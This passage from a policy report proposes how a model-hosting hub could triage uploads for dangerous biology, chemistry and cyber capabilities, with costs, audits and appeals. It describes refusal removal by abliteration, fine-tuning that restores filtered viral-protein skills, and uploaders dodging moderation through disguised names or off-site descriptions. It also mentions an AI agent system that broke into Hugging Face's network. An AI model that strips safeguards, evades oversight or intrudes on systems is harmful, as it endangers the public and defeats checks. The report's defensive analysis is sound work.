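They tested only one model design, and ESM-2 is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins to begin with. They also trained for less time than ESM-2's developers did, which probably made the filters less effective. The resources needed to undo a filter rose with model size, so they could become an obstacle for much larger models. Evo 2 is larger than any of theirs, and another team has fine-tuned it on data from 110 viruses that infect humans. According to Chan and colleagues, the fine-tuned model had a modest ability to identify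 coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

Filtering has worked somewhat better in chatbots. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), language models trained without text on dual-use biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. Still, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a training run would cost about $50.

A hub therefore shouldn't exempt a model from review because its developer filtered the training data. It would be safer to assume the model has the abilities of an unfiltered one of the same size and design. The hub can't confirm the filtering from the weights anyway. Filtering is still worth encouraging because it makes the model, as downloaded, less useful for harm, and the hub could consider it when deciding whether to gate a model after review.

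If someone restores a removed ability and uploads the result, the weights should still match those of the filtered parent, and the new model should do better than its parent on viral proteins. These signs don't prove bad intent. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on experiments with non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model.

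### The burden on harmless scientific models

The extra work would be affordable for a large hub. About 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database have open weights, or roughly 275 in about a year and a half. One specialist-day for each, at $1,600, would cost $440,000. A 20-business-day follow-up review for 8% of them would add about $700,000. The true cost would be higher, because the database covers only models described in papers, and a hub also receives student projects and unpublished fine-tunes.

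Scientists would bear much of the remaining burden. Universities make most of the publicly documented biology models, and a doctoral student may need to release the weights on the day a paper is published. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND wants more protection for biological tools and datasets, some of which are also contributing to major medical advances. Delaying every biology model would slow useful research and might lead scientists to upload their models to a site with no checks.

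Asking for safety paperwork wouldn't separate the risky models from the rest. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a documented risk assessment, and most of those are leading chatbots. Among models other than the chatbots, just 1.4% have any documented safeguards. Reviewers can infer almost nothing about a particular upload from a missing assessment, because missing assessments are normal in this field.

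The hub could reduce delays by letting scientists submit a model privately while their paper is under journal review. It could also promise an initial decision within, say, two working days. Most fine-tunes of ESM-2 could inherit an earlier decision or need only a quick benchmark. A fine-tune that predicts immune evasion should still get a full review.

### General language models with biology skills

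A domain trigger will miss most chatbots that are good at biology, because they have ordinary vocabularies and their model cards may not mention the subject. In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the model exceeded all expert human scores on SecureBio's fixed-question tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. GPT-5.5 is proprietary, but if open models trail by 6 to 12 months, some could reach its level between October 2026 and April 2027.

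High scores don't necessarily mean a model can help a novice complete laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a trial with 153 participants in which access to language models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete tasks related to making a virus. In another study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the tasks were all on a computer. The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old.

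Chatbots can also make specialised models easier to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that language-model agents could manage the first steps of working with biological tools. A hub therefore shouldn't dismiss a biological model by assuming that only experts can operate it.

For a new general model, size and compute are better first triggers than domain, and a quick biology benchmark with refusals disabled should come next. Domain is more useful for fine-tunes. If the uploader of a fine-tuned chatbot names a virology dataset or has added amino acids to the model's vocabulary, the hub should test its biology capabilities even if its parent is flagged only for cyberattacks. The added vocabulary would show up in the files, but the uploader could leave out the dataset's name.

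### Chemistry and cybersecurity

A similar trigger could work for chemistry. Many chemical models represent molecules as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds, which a hub could recognise in the tokenizer, and the entries for 69 models in Epoch AI's database mention ChEMBL, a database used mainly for drug design. But the second question would remove fewer false alarms than in biology. Drug developers need to predict toxicity to avoid it, so a harmless model and a dangerous one may have the same abilities. Chan and colleagues recount how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Small-molecule design is also one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's database, so reviewing every such model would delay a lot of medical research.

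A model's files contain no comparable signal for cybersecurity. People write attacks in the same programming languages as other software, so a model that can write attacks has the same vocabulary, inputs and outputs as any coding assistant. A hub would have to rely on benchmark scores, the uploader's stated purpose for the model, and whether the model descends from a flagged base model.

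## Names, tags and stated purpose as a trigger

People who make a model for cyberattacks often say so in its name, tags or description, though the model's files don't show this intent. A hub can check this text for every upload with almost no effort. The text is good evidence of what an uploader wants people to do with a model, but much weaker evidence of what the model can do.

### Three places to look for a purpose

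Uploaders describe a model to different readers in different places, so a hub should record three signals separately.

| Signal | Intended reader | What would count towards review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on the upload form | The hub | The uploader confirms having removed refusals or trained the model on attack code | A false answer costs nothing unless the hub checks it |
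| Model card text and tags | People deciding whether to use the model | Harmful uses among the intended ones, or a tag such as "uncensored" | Many cards are empty or very short |
| Name, sample outputs and links | People searching for a model | A name that promises attacks, or samples of working malware | Makers exaggerate |

In an invented example, somebody uploads a coding model for penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. The uploader states on the form that the model is for defence, and the model card limits its use to authorised tests, but every sample output is a program that steals passwords. The mismatch between the stated purpose and the sample outputs is a better reason to look closer than the word "attack" in the card.

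### Keyword rules and classifiers

A keyword rule checks the text for terms on a list. It is fast, and an uploader can see why it flagged a model, but it can't distinguish "generates malware" from "refuses to generate malware". A language-model classifier reads the whole description and answers a question, such as whether the uploader advertises attacks. It could detect that the penetration-testing model's samples contradict its card.

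*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a keyword rule with Llama 3.3 70B at classifying 2,436 language models from their metadata. Half of the models were "uncensored", meaning they lacked effective safeguards, and half had documented safety training. The keyword rule classified 74% of the models correctly, and Llama 85%.

Most of the keyword rule's errors were probably false alarms. Of the 1,218 uncensored models, 866 had an "uncensored" tag that the rule should have found. With that many tagged, the published averages are possible only if the rule caught nearly all the uncensored models and flagged about half the ordinary ones. Developers who take safety seriously tend to discuss harmful content in their model cards, which is enough to trigger a keyword rule.

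Lin and colleagues' own method, UFinder, classified 99% of models correctly by also using information about related models and datasets. It links each model to the parent models and training datasets named in its metadata, then combines the model's description with those of everything linked to it. The card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B didn't mention safeguards but named a training dataset known to contain harmful text. UFinder classified the model as uncensored, and in a later test the model answered 93% of harmful requests.

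A hub shouldn't expect the same accuracy on ordinary uploads. The labels came largely from the same metadata that the methods use, and half the test models were uncensored, compared with perhaps 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face. At that base rate, only about one in six flagged models would be uncensored, even with 99% sensitivity and specificity. UFinder also mislabelled Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary Meta model, because its model card includes a warning about risky outputs.

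### The GLM-5.3 removal

The GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face removed in early October 2026 had the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Abliteration is a way to remove a model's refusals by finding the pattern of internal activity that leads to them and editing the weights so that the model can no longer produce it.

Stokel-Walker found many similar models still on the site in November. They included the same maker's other stripped version of GLM-5.3, which supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. A different account described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested its ability to write ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a person types.

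The removed model would have been just as capable under a plain name, since even the ordinary release that Fasano and colleagues tested is good at hacking. Z.ai reports in its model card, under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", that the release scored 105 on the two-hour version of the ExploitGym test, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai didn't present it as a tool for attacks, so a rule about stated purpose would let it through. A keyword rule would probably flag it, but only because Z.ai was open about the results.

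Hugging Face bans models designed for attacks. To enforce the ban, it needs to know why somebody made a model, and a name that advertises an attack capability is strong evidence of that purpose. A hub could therefore send a model with such a name straight to the staff who enforce its content policy, and separately assess whether the model is likely to have the advertised capability.

People who publish models without refusals dispute that removing refusals shows a harmful purpose. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Weidmann, who developed the refusal-removal tool Heretic, compared AI models to search engines and said criminals use them because they are "tools". He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish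 the basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

A hub has reason to review any model that can write working exploits, whatever its maker intended. Weidmann's argument is about motives, so it doesn't remove that reason. He is right that most models with their safeguards removed have no clearly criminal purpose. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

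### The Monet study

The most detailed evidence on searching for models advertised for harmful uses is about image generators. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked for models made for harmful services on eight hubs, including Hugging Face and Civitai, a popular site for image models.

They sorted the uses that seven of the hubs prohibit or restrict in their policies into ten categories, including violence, sexual content and deepfakes of real people. The eighth hub, CivArchive, publishes no policies. They then drew up 99 keywords and entered them into the hubs' search engines, which returned 42,906 candidate models.

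GPT-5 classified each candidate using its title, tags, description and sample images. It classified 28,948 candidates as text-to-image models, and 23,947 of those as advertising a harmful service. The total counts different versions of a model, and copies on different hubs, separately.

Two experts checked a random sample of 500 models at each stage. In the first stage, GPT-5 identified 90% of the image models, with no false positives. In the second stage, it flagged 94% of the harmful models, and 88% of the models it flagged were harmful. A harmful model found by the keyword search therefore had roughly an 85% chance of reaching the final list (0.90 × 0.94).

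As with 10a Labs' search, there is no way to tell from this one how many models with bland descriptions it missed, so Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound. Precision would also be lower on ordinary uploads, because the search had already selected models with suspicious words. GPT-5 labelled 83% of the image models in this pool as harmful.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the advertising was accurate by generating images with 170 of the advertised models and 18 of the base models they were built on. Another AI model rated the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised use, the advertised models averaged 3.42, or 3.49 with their makers' recommended activation words. The base models averaged 3.07 across all the prompts. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the makers' descriptions were broadly true and that base models with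 no such advertising produced images that were only somewhat less harmful.

These results may not fully apply to capability review, because about three-quarters of the models advertised sexual content and none of the ten categories covers pathogens or cyberattacks. Makers of sexual image models often want a large audience, and many link to pages where they sell images or premium models, but somebody sharing a tool for designing pathogens might want very few users.

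### How much model cards contain

Many uploads have no description. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 67% of nearly 1.9 million models on Hugging Face had a card, and the median card was about 238 words long. If new uploads follow the same pattern, around 800 of the 2,500 models added each day have no card, which is far too many to treat a missing card as suspicious.

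Software also has trouble extracting the relevant parts of existing model cards. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic documentation tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool extracted limitations for 16.7% of them, a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%, and an intended use for none.

The zero probably reflects how the tool parses cards more than what people write in them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found descriptions of unsuitable uses in about 60 of 100 cards, though developers rarely covered safety in depth. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended use, limitations or risks in 12 of 18 cards for popular models. A hub would do better to process the prose with a language model than to rely on the data fields.

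The most popular models have fuller cards, but keyword rules would flag too many of them. Of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% included safety information, although only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The documentation for 256 of the 500 contained at least one term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so a rule that looked for those terms would flag about half of these models.

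Tags are not much more complete. Only 16.5% of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label.

Developers have ordinary reasons for leaving information out of a model's documentation. Tang and colleagues interviewed some who had written careful sections on risks and received no response from users. Others did not disclose their training data because it was copyrighted or commercially valuable, and one asked why anyone would want to share a model's weaknesses. A missing section on misuse is therefore poor evidence that the uploader is hiding something.

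### Hiding from the hub while staying findable

An uploader can avoid this trigger by choosing other words. That takes no money or skill and doesn't weaken the model, but it usually shrinks the audience. One account that 10a Labs studied had published 936 compressed copies of models without safeguards, and chose which models to copy by looking for keywords in their names and metadata. It would not have copied a model without those keywords, so that model would have been distributed less widely.

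Some uploaders disguise the spelling of a word in a model's name to attract users while avoiding detection. Wang and colleagues found 66 such names by hand. There were probably more, since a keyword search would miss many of them. But a disguised word must still be readable to attract people, and a language model can often read it too.

Hubs have more trouble noticing a model when its description is on another website. CivArchive lists image models and links to files stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced its links to 942 repositories on Hugging Face and found that 80% had an empty model card or none. Users could find the files through CivArchive, but moderators had almost no information about them on Hugging Face's own pages.

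Journalists have found hidden models by using outside sources and looking at neighbouring files. The reporter of 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* started from two researchers' spreadsheet of models that Civitai had deleted. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described a celebrity video model that had an innocent file name but was stored in a directory with many pornographic models. A hub could do the same checks by reading the indexes that link to its files and by judging each file alongside the rest of its folder.

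The trigger still misses anyone who doesn't need strangers to find the model, such as a person who sends a private link to a few associates. Even a handful of users could cause great harm, especially in biology.

Stated purpose also misses dangerous models whose uploaders aren't hiding anything. A company may release a strong general model with an accurate description that never mentions attacks, and a hobbyist may not realise that a fine-tune has become better at hacking. Most models with dangerous capabilities probably come from uploaders like these. If so, stated purpose has low sensitivity for the models a hub most needs to find, even if it reliably catches those advertised for harm.

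### GitHub's test of context

GitHub's rule on AI tools covers sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda and sexually explicit media of people without their consent. It applies to projects designed for such uses and to those that "encourage" or "suggest" them. To decide whether the rule applies, GitHub looks beyond the wording of a project's description and considers how the project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to, and what kind of help its maintainers give users.

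A similar test would have given Hugging Face more evidence in the GLM-5.3 case. Its staff could have compared the maker's other models and read any advice the maker gave to users. They might then have treated the two abliterated versions alike, since the wording was the only clear difference between them. 10a Labs also found that the documentation of applications contains more information about how people use a model than the model's own page does.

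Judging context takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. A hub could have a language model summarize the model card, sample outputs, linked pages and the account's other uploads, and ask a person to decide the unclear cases. The result would still be a judgement about purpose, so it couldn't replace a test of ability.

### Legitimate models with alarming descriptions

After an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026, the company's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 because commercial models blocked the real attack data they had to submit. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) advises other security teams to set up their own open model before they need one. A model fine-tuned for investigating attacks would have a model card full of words like "malware" and "exploit".

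Other legitimate users have similar needs. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Safety researchers' uploads would also trigger keyword rules. The models from *Deep Ignorance*, for example, were not trained on dual-use biology, and it would be hard to explain why without mentioning biological weapons.

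Uploaders may add alarming words on purpose. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had put 107 politically sensitive but irrelevant Chinese phrases into the cards of 12 image models. The developers wanted to trace stolen copies, and the phrases could also cause strictly moderated sites to remove those copies.

A keyword match should therefore lead to a closer reading, not removal. But a defensive purpose shouldn't exempt a model from a benchmark, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. If the model needs a full review, the hub could keep it available to verified security teams in the meantime.

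### What a false answer is good for

The questions on an upload form should be about facts the hub can check, such as whether the uploader removed or weakened the model's refusals, rather than opinions, such as whether the model is dangerous.

Lin and colleagues used a test that would help a hub check an uploader's stated purpose. They gave 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored and 22 ordinary models. On average, the uncensored models answered 69% of the requests and the ordinary ones 23%. Individual models vary, so a hub should compare each upload with its parent model instead of using one cut-off for all. If the parent answers 20% of the requests and the upload answers 80%, the upload has lost most of the parent's refusals, whatever the uploader put on the form.

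The hub could run this test on a random 5% of uploads, or about 125 models a day. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least 10 minutes, so installation alone would take about 21 machine-hours a day. If the test always exposed a false answer, the chance of catching an account would be:

chance of being caught at least once = 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of uploads with false answers

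If each upload has a 5% chance of being spot-checked, the chance that an account has at least one upload checked is 5% for one upload, 40% for ten and 99% for ninety. Spot checks would therefore work mainly against accounts with many uploads, but 10a Labs found that 61% of the makers of stripped models had published only one.

Once the hub discovers a false answer, it can act without proving that the uploader meant harm or that the model is dangerous. Hugging Face can already suspend or permanently close accounts that break its content policy, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. As with a false answer about a model's parent, the hub should also check the account's other uploads.

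Some wrong answers will be honest mistakes. A person who merges two models may not know that one had already lost its refusals. This question therefore needs a "don't know" option too, and the hub should let people correct a first mistake before it penalises them.

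## Combining the triggers into one review queue

Each trigger misses models that another can catch. For example, a size trigger misses small protein models, but a domain trigger can identify them by their tokenizers. A hub therefore needs several triggers, and it should check them in a sensible order because some take far more resources to check than others. No hub has published a queue like the one proposed here, and the numbers in the worked example are invented.

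Parts of the queue already exist. Civitai, a site for image models, keeps a list of models built to produce sexual images of children. It blocks new uploads of those models and searches its whole collection for copies every day, according to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report for the child-safety nonprofit Thorn.

### The order of checks

The hub should start with checks that are cheap and hard to fool.

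1. Match copies. The hub calculates a hash of each weight file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and looks for it among the files it has already reviewed. If the uploader declares a quantised copy or another close derivative, the hub compares its weight fingerprint with the named parent's. A confirmed match inherits the earlier decision, even if that decision was a refusal.
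2. Read the files. The header gives the model's size, and the tokenizer and input layers often reveal its domain.
3. Scan for lineage. The hub compares the fingerprint with those of all its flagged base models. If this reveals an undeclared copy, the copy inherits the earlier decision too.
4. Read the declarations. These include the named parent, the training compute, the model card and the answers on the upload form.
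5. Take a second look at flagged models. This usually means a quick benchmark with refusals disabled. For a doubtful lineage match, it means a second kind of lineage test.
6. Send the models that still look worrying to full review.

The hub can check the declarations against the files by reading the files first. A declaration can add a reason for review but can't cancel one. If the uploader answered "no parent" and the scan found a parent, the contradiction is a reason for review. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports an inconsistency only when strong evidence from the weights contradicts an explicit claim, never when the field is blank. A hub could adopt the same policy.

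Civitai has considered something like the second look for every upload. According to Portnoff and Simpson, the company researched running models with fixed prompts on a dedicated group of chips and having software check the results. As of April 2025, it didn't have enough hardware to do this at full scale and wasn't testing models before hosting them. With a triage rule, a hub would need to run such tests on only a few hundred models a week.

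### One invented week

Suppose a hub receives 10,000 uploads in a week, and 6,000 of them inherit an earlier decision. Among the other 4,000, the lineage trigger flags 200 models, size 40, domain 60 and stated purpose 30. Because 30 models have two flags each, these 330 flags cover 300 models, which the hub looks at again. This second look clears 260 and leaves 40 for full review. The hub also fully reviews 10 of the 3,700 unflagged models, chosen at random, for a total of 50 full reviews.

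As in the earlier example, suppose that 10 of the week's uploads need review. The table shows where they end up.

| Group | Models | Need review |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit an earlier decision | 6,000 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 3,700 | 2 |
| Flagged, then cleared by the second look | 260 | 1 |
| Flagged and sent to full review | 40 | 7 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10 |

The first row is zero because an upload doesn't need review if an earlier one covers it. This assumes the hub matches copies correctly, so it should recheck a few of the 6,000 matches each week by comparing the complete weights.

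At $500 per quick benchmark, the second look costs up to $150,000 a week, or $7.8 million a year. Fifty one-day reviews at $1,600 each cost $80,000 a week, or about $4.2 million a year. The second look is the larger expense, and the hub can reduce it by using a cheaper check where one will do. For example, a language model can often clear a purpose flag by reading the whole model card. If each full review took 20 business days instead of one, staff alone would cost $83 million a year, and the hub would have to be much stricter about what it sent to review.

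Letting copies inherit decisions saves the most work. If the hub treated all 10,000 uploads as new and flagged them at the same rate, it would have to look again at 750 models instead of 300.

### Any trigger, several triggers or a score

In the example, a model goes to the second look if any trigger flags it. The hub could instead require flags from at least two triggers. Suppose 3 of the 30 models with two flags need review.

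| Rule | Models flagged | Need review | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any trigger | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 80% |
| At least two triggers | 30 | 3 | 10% | 30% |

Requiring two triggers cuts the review work by 90% but misses 7 of the 10 models that need review, because many dangerous models set off only one. For example, a new virus-design model may be small, have no flagged parent and come with an accurate, harmless-sounding description, so it would set off only the domain trigger.

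A score is a compromise that gives more weight to stronger evidence. The usual method is to calculate a likelihood ratio for each trigger:

likelihood ratio = share of models needing review that have the trigger ÷ share of other models that have it

Suppose 5 of the 200 models flagged for lineage need review. The trigger then covers 50% of the 10 models that need review and 4.9% of the other 3,990, for a ratio of about 10. If 2 of the 60 models flagged for domain need review, that ratio is about 14. Before any check, the odds that one of the 4,000 models needs review are 10 to 3,990, or about 0.0025. For a model with both triggers, the odds become:

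0.0025 × 10 × 14 ≈ 0.35

This is a probability of about 26%. But in the example, only 10% of the models with two flags need review, so the score is too high for a typical model with two flags. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the triggers are independent, and they often aren't. A fine-tune of a flagged protein model usually has both a lineage flag and a domain flag for the same reason.

A hub would also need many completed reviews to estimate these ratios. Until then, it could flag models that meet any trigger and use a rough score only to decide which of the 300 to look at first. A few kinds of models, such as those that write whole viral genomes, should go straight to full review whatever their score.

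No signal should be able to lower the score. Bin Adil and Aamir allow no negative weights in their lineage tool's formula, since somebody could exploit one by inflating the signal it applies to. Likewise, a hub should not subtract points for a long model card or a statement that the model is for defence, because uploaders would soon learn to add both.

Combining signals can also help within a single check, as Lin and colleagues found when they added information about related models and datasets to each model's own description.

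### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Source of the signal | Cost to the hub | Cost of evasion | Trace left by evasion | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | File header | Almost nothing | High, since a smaller model is usually weaker | Missing layers or unreadable files | Large but ordinary models |
| Training compute | Uploader's figure | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Benchmark scores that are too high for the figure | Old models that used compute inefficiently |
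| Declared descent | Parent field | A few database lookups | Almost nothing | None if the field is optional, a false answer if it is mandatory | Harmless fine-tunes of flagged models |
| Descent found in the weights | Sampled weights | About two minutes of computer time | Fairly high, since disguise tends to damage the model | Lineage signals that disagree | Chance matches, and the same harmless fine-tunes |
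| Scientific domain | Tokenizer, input layers and model card | Seconds, or a short test | High for specialised models, low for chatbots | Layers that fit only proteins or DNA | Ordinary research models |
| Stated purpose | Name, tags, model card and form | One reading by a language model | No money, but fewer people find the model | Sample outputs, outside links and the account's other uploads | Defensive tools and honest warnings |

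The triggers that are easy to avoid are still worth using because they take very little effort to run and most people who upload a capable model aren't trying to hide it. To catch the few who are, the hub needs the weight scan, the parameter count and the capability tests.

### What random audits can prove

The hub audits 10 randomly chosen unflagged models a week, because reviewing only flagged models would never reveal what its triggers miss. This adds up to 520 audits a year, out of about 192,000 unflagged models.

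Suppose all 520 audits find nothing. If a share m of the unflagged models needed review, the chance of this result would be:

chance of no finds = (1 − m)⁵²⁰

This falls to 5% when m is nearly 0.6%, so a clean year is still consistent with a miss rate that high, or about 1,100 missed models.

In the example, only 520 models need review in the year, so a clean year of audits is very weak evidence that the triggers work well. If the triggers missed all 520, the audits would have about a one in four chance of finding none. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the hub would need about 3,000 clean audits, which would cost $4.8 million at one specialist-day each.

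A hub can find more of the missed models by concentrating audits on groups where misses are more likely, such as the models cleared on the second look. In the example, 1 of those 260 models needs review, compared with 2 of the 3,700 unflagged ones, so an audit of a cleared model is about seven times as likely to find a miss.

The hub could also audit near misses more often, such as models just below the size cut-off. Suppose 300 of the unflagged models are near misses and they include one of the two missed models. If the hub uses six of its ten weekly audits on near misses and four on the other 3,400 models, it will find about 1.1 missed models a year on average, compared with about 0.3 if it picks all ten at random.

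Auditing near misses at a higher rate leaves the hub less certain about the ordinary models. Those 3,400 models would get only 208 audits a year, and even if the audits found nothing, there could still be about 2,500 misses. The hub also has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates its total misses. A near miss has a 6 in 300 chance of an audit each week, so each dangerous one found counts as 50 in the estimate. An ordinary model has a 4 in 3,400 chance, so each dangerous one found counts as 850.

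Fast-spreading models deserve extra attention because a mistake about one affects more people. If new uploads follow the pattern on Hugging Face, where 1.5% of repositories account for nearly all downloads, about 56 of the week's 3,700 unflagged models will become popular. A quick benchmark for each would cost around $28,000 a week. The hub could run it when downloads start to climb, though by then many people would have copies. It should also keep some audits fully random, since a person planning an attack needs only one download.

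The hub could measure sensitivity directly by testing its triggers on models it already knows are dangerous. Staff could submit 100 altered versions of flagged models through ordinary-looking accounts, without publishing them, and count how many the triggers catch. If the triggers catch 90, their true sensitivity for models of that kind is probably between 83% and 95%. This estimate is far more precise than any that 520 random audits could provide, but it covers only the kinds of model that staff thought to include, while random audits can also find kinds that nobody expected.

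### Whether flagged models wait offline

The first four checks take minutes, so most models can go online almost immediately. In the example, 3% of uploads wait for a second look and 0.4% wait for a full review. The 10 random picks can stay online during their audits because nothing about them looks suspicious.

Meta's ad review is a precedent for checking models before publication. According to Portnoff and Simpson, the review starts automatically before an ad runs and usually ends within 24 hours, and Meta may review the ad again once it is live. Models are much harder to check than ads, but a hub has a stronger reason to hold flagged models until they are reviewed, because it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas Meta can stop showing a bad ad at any time.

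The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread even after release, so a hub that publishes first and reviews later still gets some of the benefit of review.

Without a deadline, the hub could hold a model indefinitely, effectively banning it without anyone having to justify the ban. The hub could allow two working days for the second look and 20 for a full review. If it misses the first deadline, it should probably publish the model, because only 8 of the 300 models at that stage need review. If it misses the second, it would be safer to release the model only to verified users, because 7 of the 40 models at that stage need review.

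The hub can meet these deadlines only if it has some spare capacity. When uploads arrive at random and review times vary widely, queueing theory gives a simple upper limit:

average wait for a free reviewer ≤ 1 ÷ (reviews the team can do per week − reviews that arrive per week)

If 50 models arrive for review each week, they may wait nearly a week on average for a team that can review 51. With a team that can review 60, the average wait would be less than a day.

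### Appeals

An uploader whose model is refused should get a written reason and be able to ask a different reviewer to check the decision. Disputes about lineage are fairly easy to settle if the hub uses a public tool such as Bin Adil and Aamir's, because anyone can repeat the comparison with the same version of the tool's database. Disputes about capability are harder to settle because the hub may not want to reveal its test questions, but it could let an independent expert see them in confidence.

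Some rejected models can return after changes. Portnoff and Simpson report that Civitai removed 282 models because they could produce sexual images of children, and that 15 of them returned after somebody added safeguards. A hub that reviews dangerous capabilities should not readmit a model just because it refuses harmful requests again, since other people can remove those refusals. The uploader would need to show that the model no longer has the dangerous capability or never had it.

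Consistent written reasons would also help outsiders judge the hub. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it treated two similar versions of GLM-5.3 differently, so it was unclear whether this was a policy or an oversight.

### How much of the rule to publish

If a hub publishes its rule, honest developers can plan for it. A company with a large model can submit it privately before launch, and a student can find out in advance that a protein classifier won't need a full review. But others may change their uploads to stay below the thresholds.

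Publishing a trigger is riskier when uploaders can easily avoid it. A hub can publish its size cut-off with little risk, but it should be more careful with the exact words that raise a purpose flag, because changing a word takes no effort. It should also keep its benchmark questions and its selection of audits secret.

The hub can watch for people trying to stay below a published cut-off by comparing how many new models fall just below it before and after the announcement. The earlier count matters because model sizes naturally cluster around popular values. For example, if the cut-off is 40 billion parameters and the hub normally receives five new base models a month just below it, but receives 20 in the month after publication, it should take a second look at all 20.

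If honest uploaders learn that a paragraph on biological risks leads to a two-day wait, some will leave it out next time, making the rule less effective. The hub could prevent this by promising never to hold a model solely because its uploader warned about risks.

Publishing information about individual models requires more caution than publishing the rule. Civitai has considered asking uploaders for more safety information, but worries that the information could guide people to models without proper safeguards. A public ranking of models by risk score would have the same problem. The hub could instead publish totals, such as how many models each trigger flagged and how many of those needed review.

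### When files change after review

An uploader can replace the files in a repository at any time, so the hub should attach its decision to the files' hashes rather than the repository's name. New weights would go through the queue from the start, but a change to the model card would need only another check of stated purpose. While a new version waits, people could still download the approved one, which matters for developers who publish many small updates.

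The hub should compare each update with the version its reviewers tested. If it compared each one only with the previous version, a series of small changes could add up to a very different model without any single change looking important.

When the hub adds a base model to its flagged list, it should search the models already on the site for descendants. If it has stored their fingerprints, it wouldn't need to read the weights again. Fingerprints of 3 million models would take up about 4.5 terabytes, which is easily affordable. The hub could look first at the descendants that already have many downloads.

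### Signs that the rule is failing

The clearest sign of a gap in the triggers would be someone outside the hub discovering a dangerous model that no trigger flagged. The hub should find out which check could have caught it, then search for similar models.

If full reviews usually find about 28 dangerous models in four weeks and then find only four, uploaders may have learned to avoid the triggers, or there may be fewer dangerous models. The hub could repeat its test with known models to see which is more likely. If the triggers catch as many as before, they at least still work on familiar kinds of model.

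A trigger may also become too broad. As more base models join the flagged list, the lineage trigger could flag 1,000 models a week instead of 200, and reviewers might start clearing them without much thought. A rising share of successful appeals would suggest that the hub is holding back too many harmless models. If the second look clears nearly everything from one trigger for months, the hub should narrow that trigger, unless the rare models the trigger catches would be exceptionally harmful.

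### What happened to the models that Civitai banned

A hub's rule can work well and still move the problem to another site. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Most imitated female celebrities, and people used many of them to make sexual images without consent. Civitai gave the uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the files.

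Users spent that time making copies. 404 Media reports that a group with hundreds of members organised on the chat service Discord and moved the models to Hugging Face, using software that could transfer them in batches. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and more than 5,000 of them turned up on Hugging Face by July. Many had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. Users found them through a separate website by entering a model's old name, old web address or file hash.

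Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find the copies, but it relied largely on reports. After Transformer sent it a list of addresses in July 2025, Hugging Face removed only some of the models and didn't ban the most active uploaders. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that many similar tools were still on the site.

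Wang and colleagues found that 79% of the harmful image models added to the index site CivArchive that April arrived the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. As of May 2026, CivArchive still offered access to 997 models that Civitai had removed.

The bans made the models harder to find for people who didn't know about the archive. But if a hub announces a removal in advance, people know to copy the model before that date. If a capability review finds a serious danger, the hub should stop downloads before hearing the uploader's appeal.

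Large language models may be harder to move than image models. About 95% of the harmful image models in Wang and colleagues' study were adapters, small files that are cheap to store. A full copy of GLM-5.3, with 700 billion parameters at two bytes each, is about 1.4 terabytes. Few volunteers could store and distribute thousands of models that size, but a handful of copies would be enough to keep one dangerous model available. Adapters for large language models are also small, so a ban on a dangerous adapter could fail the same way Civitai's did.

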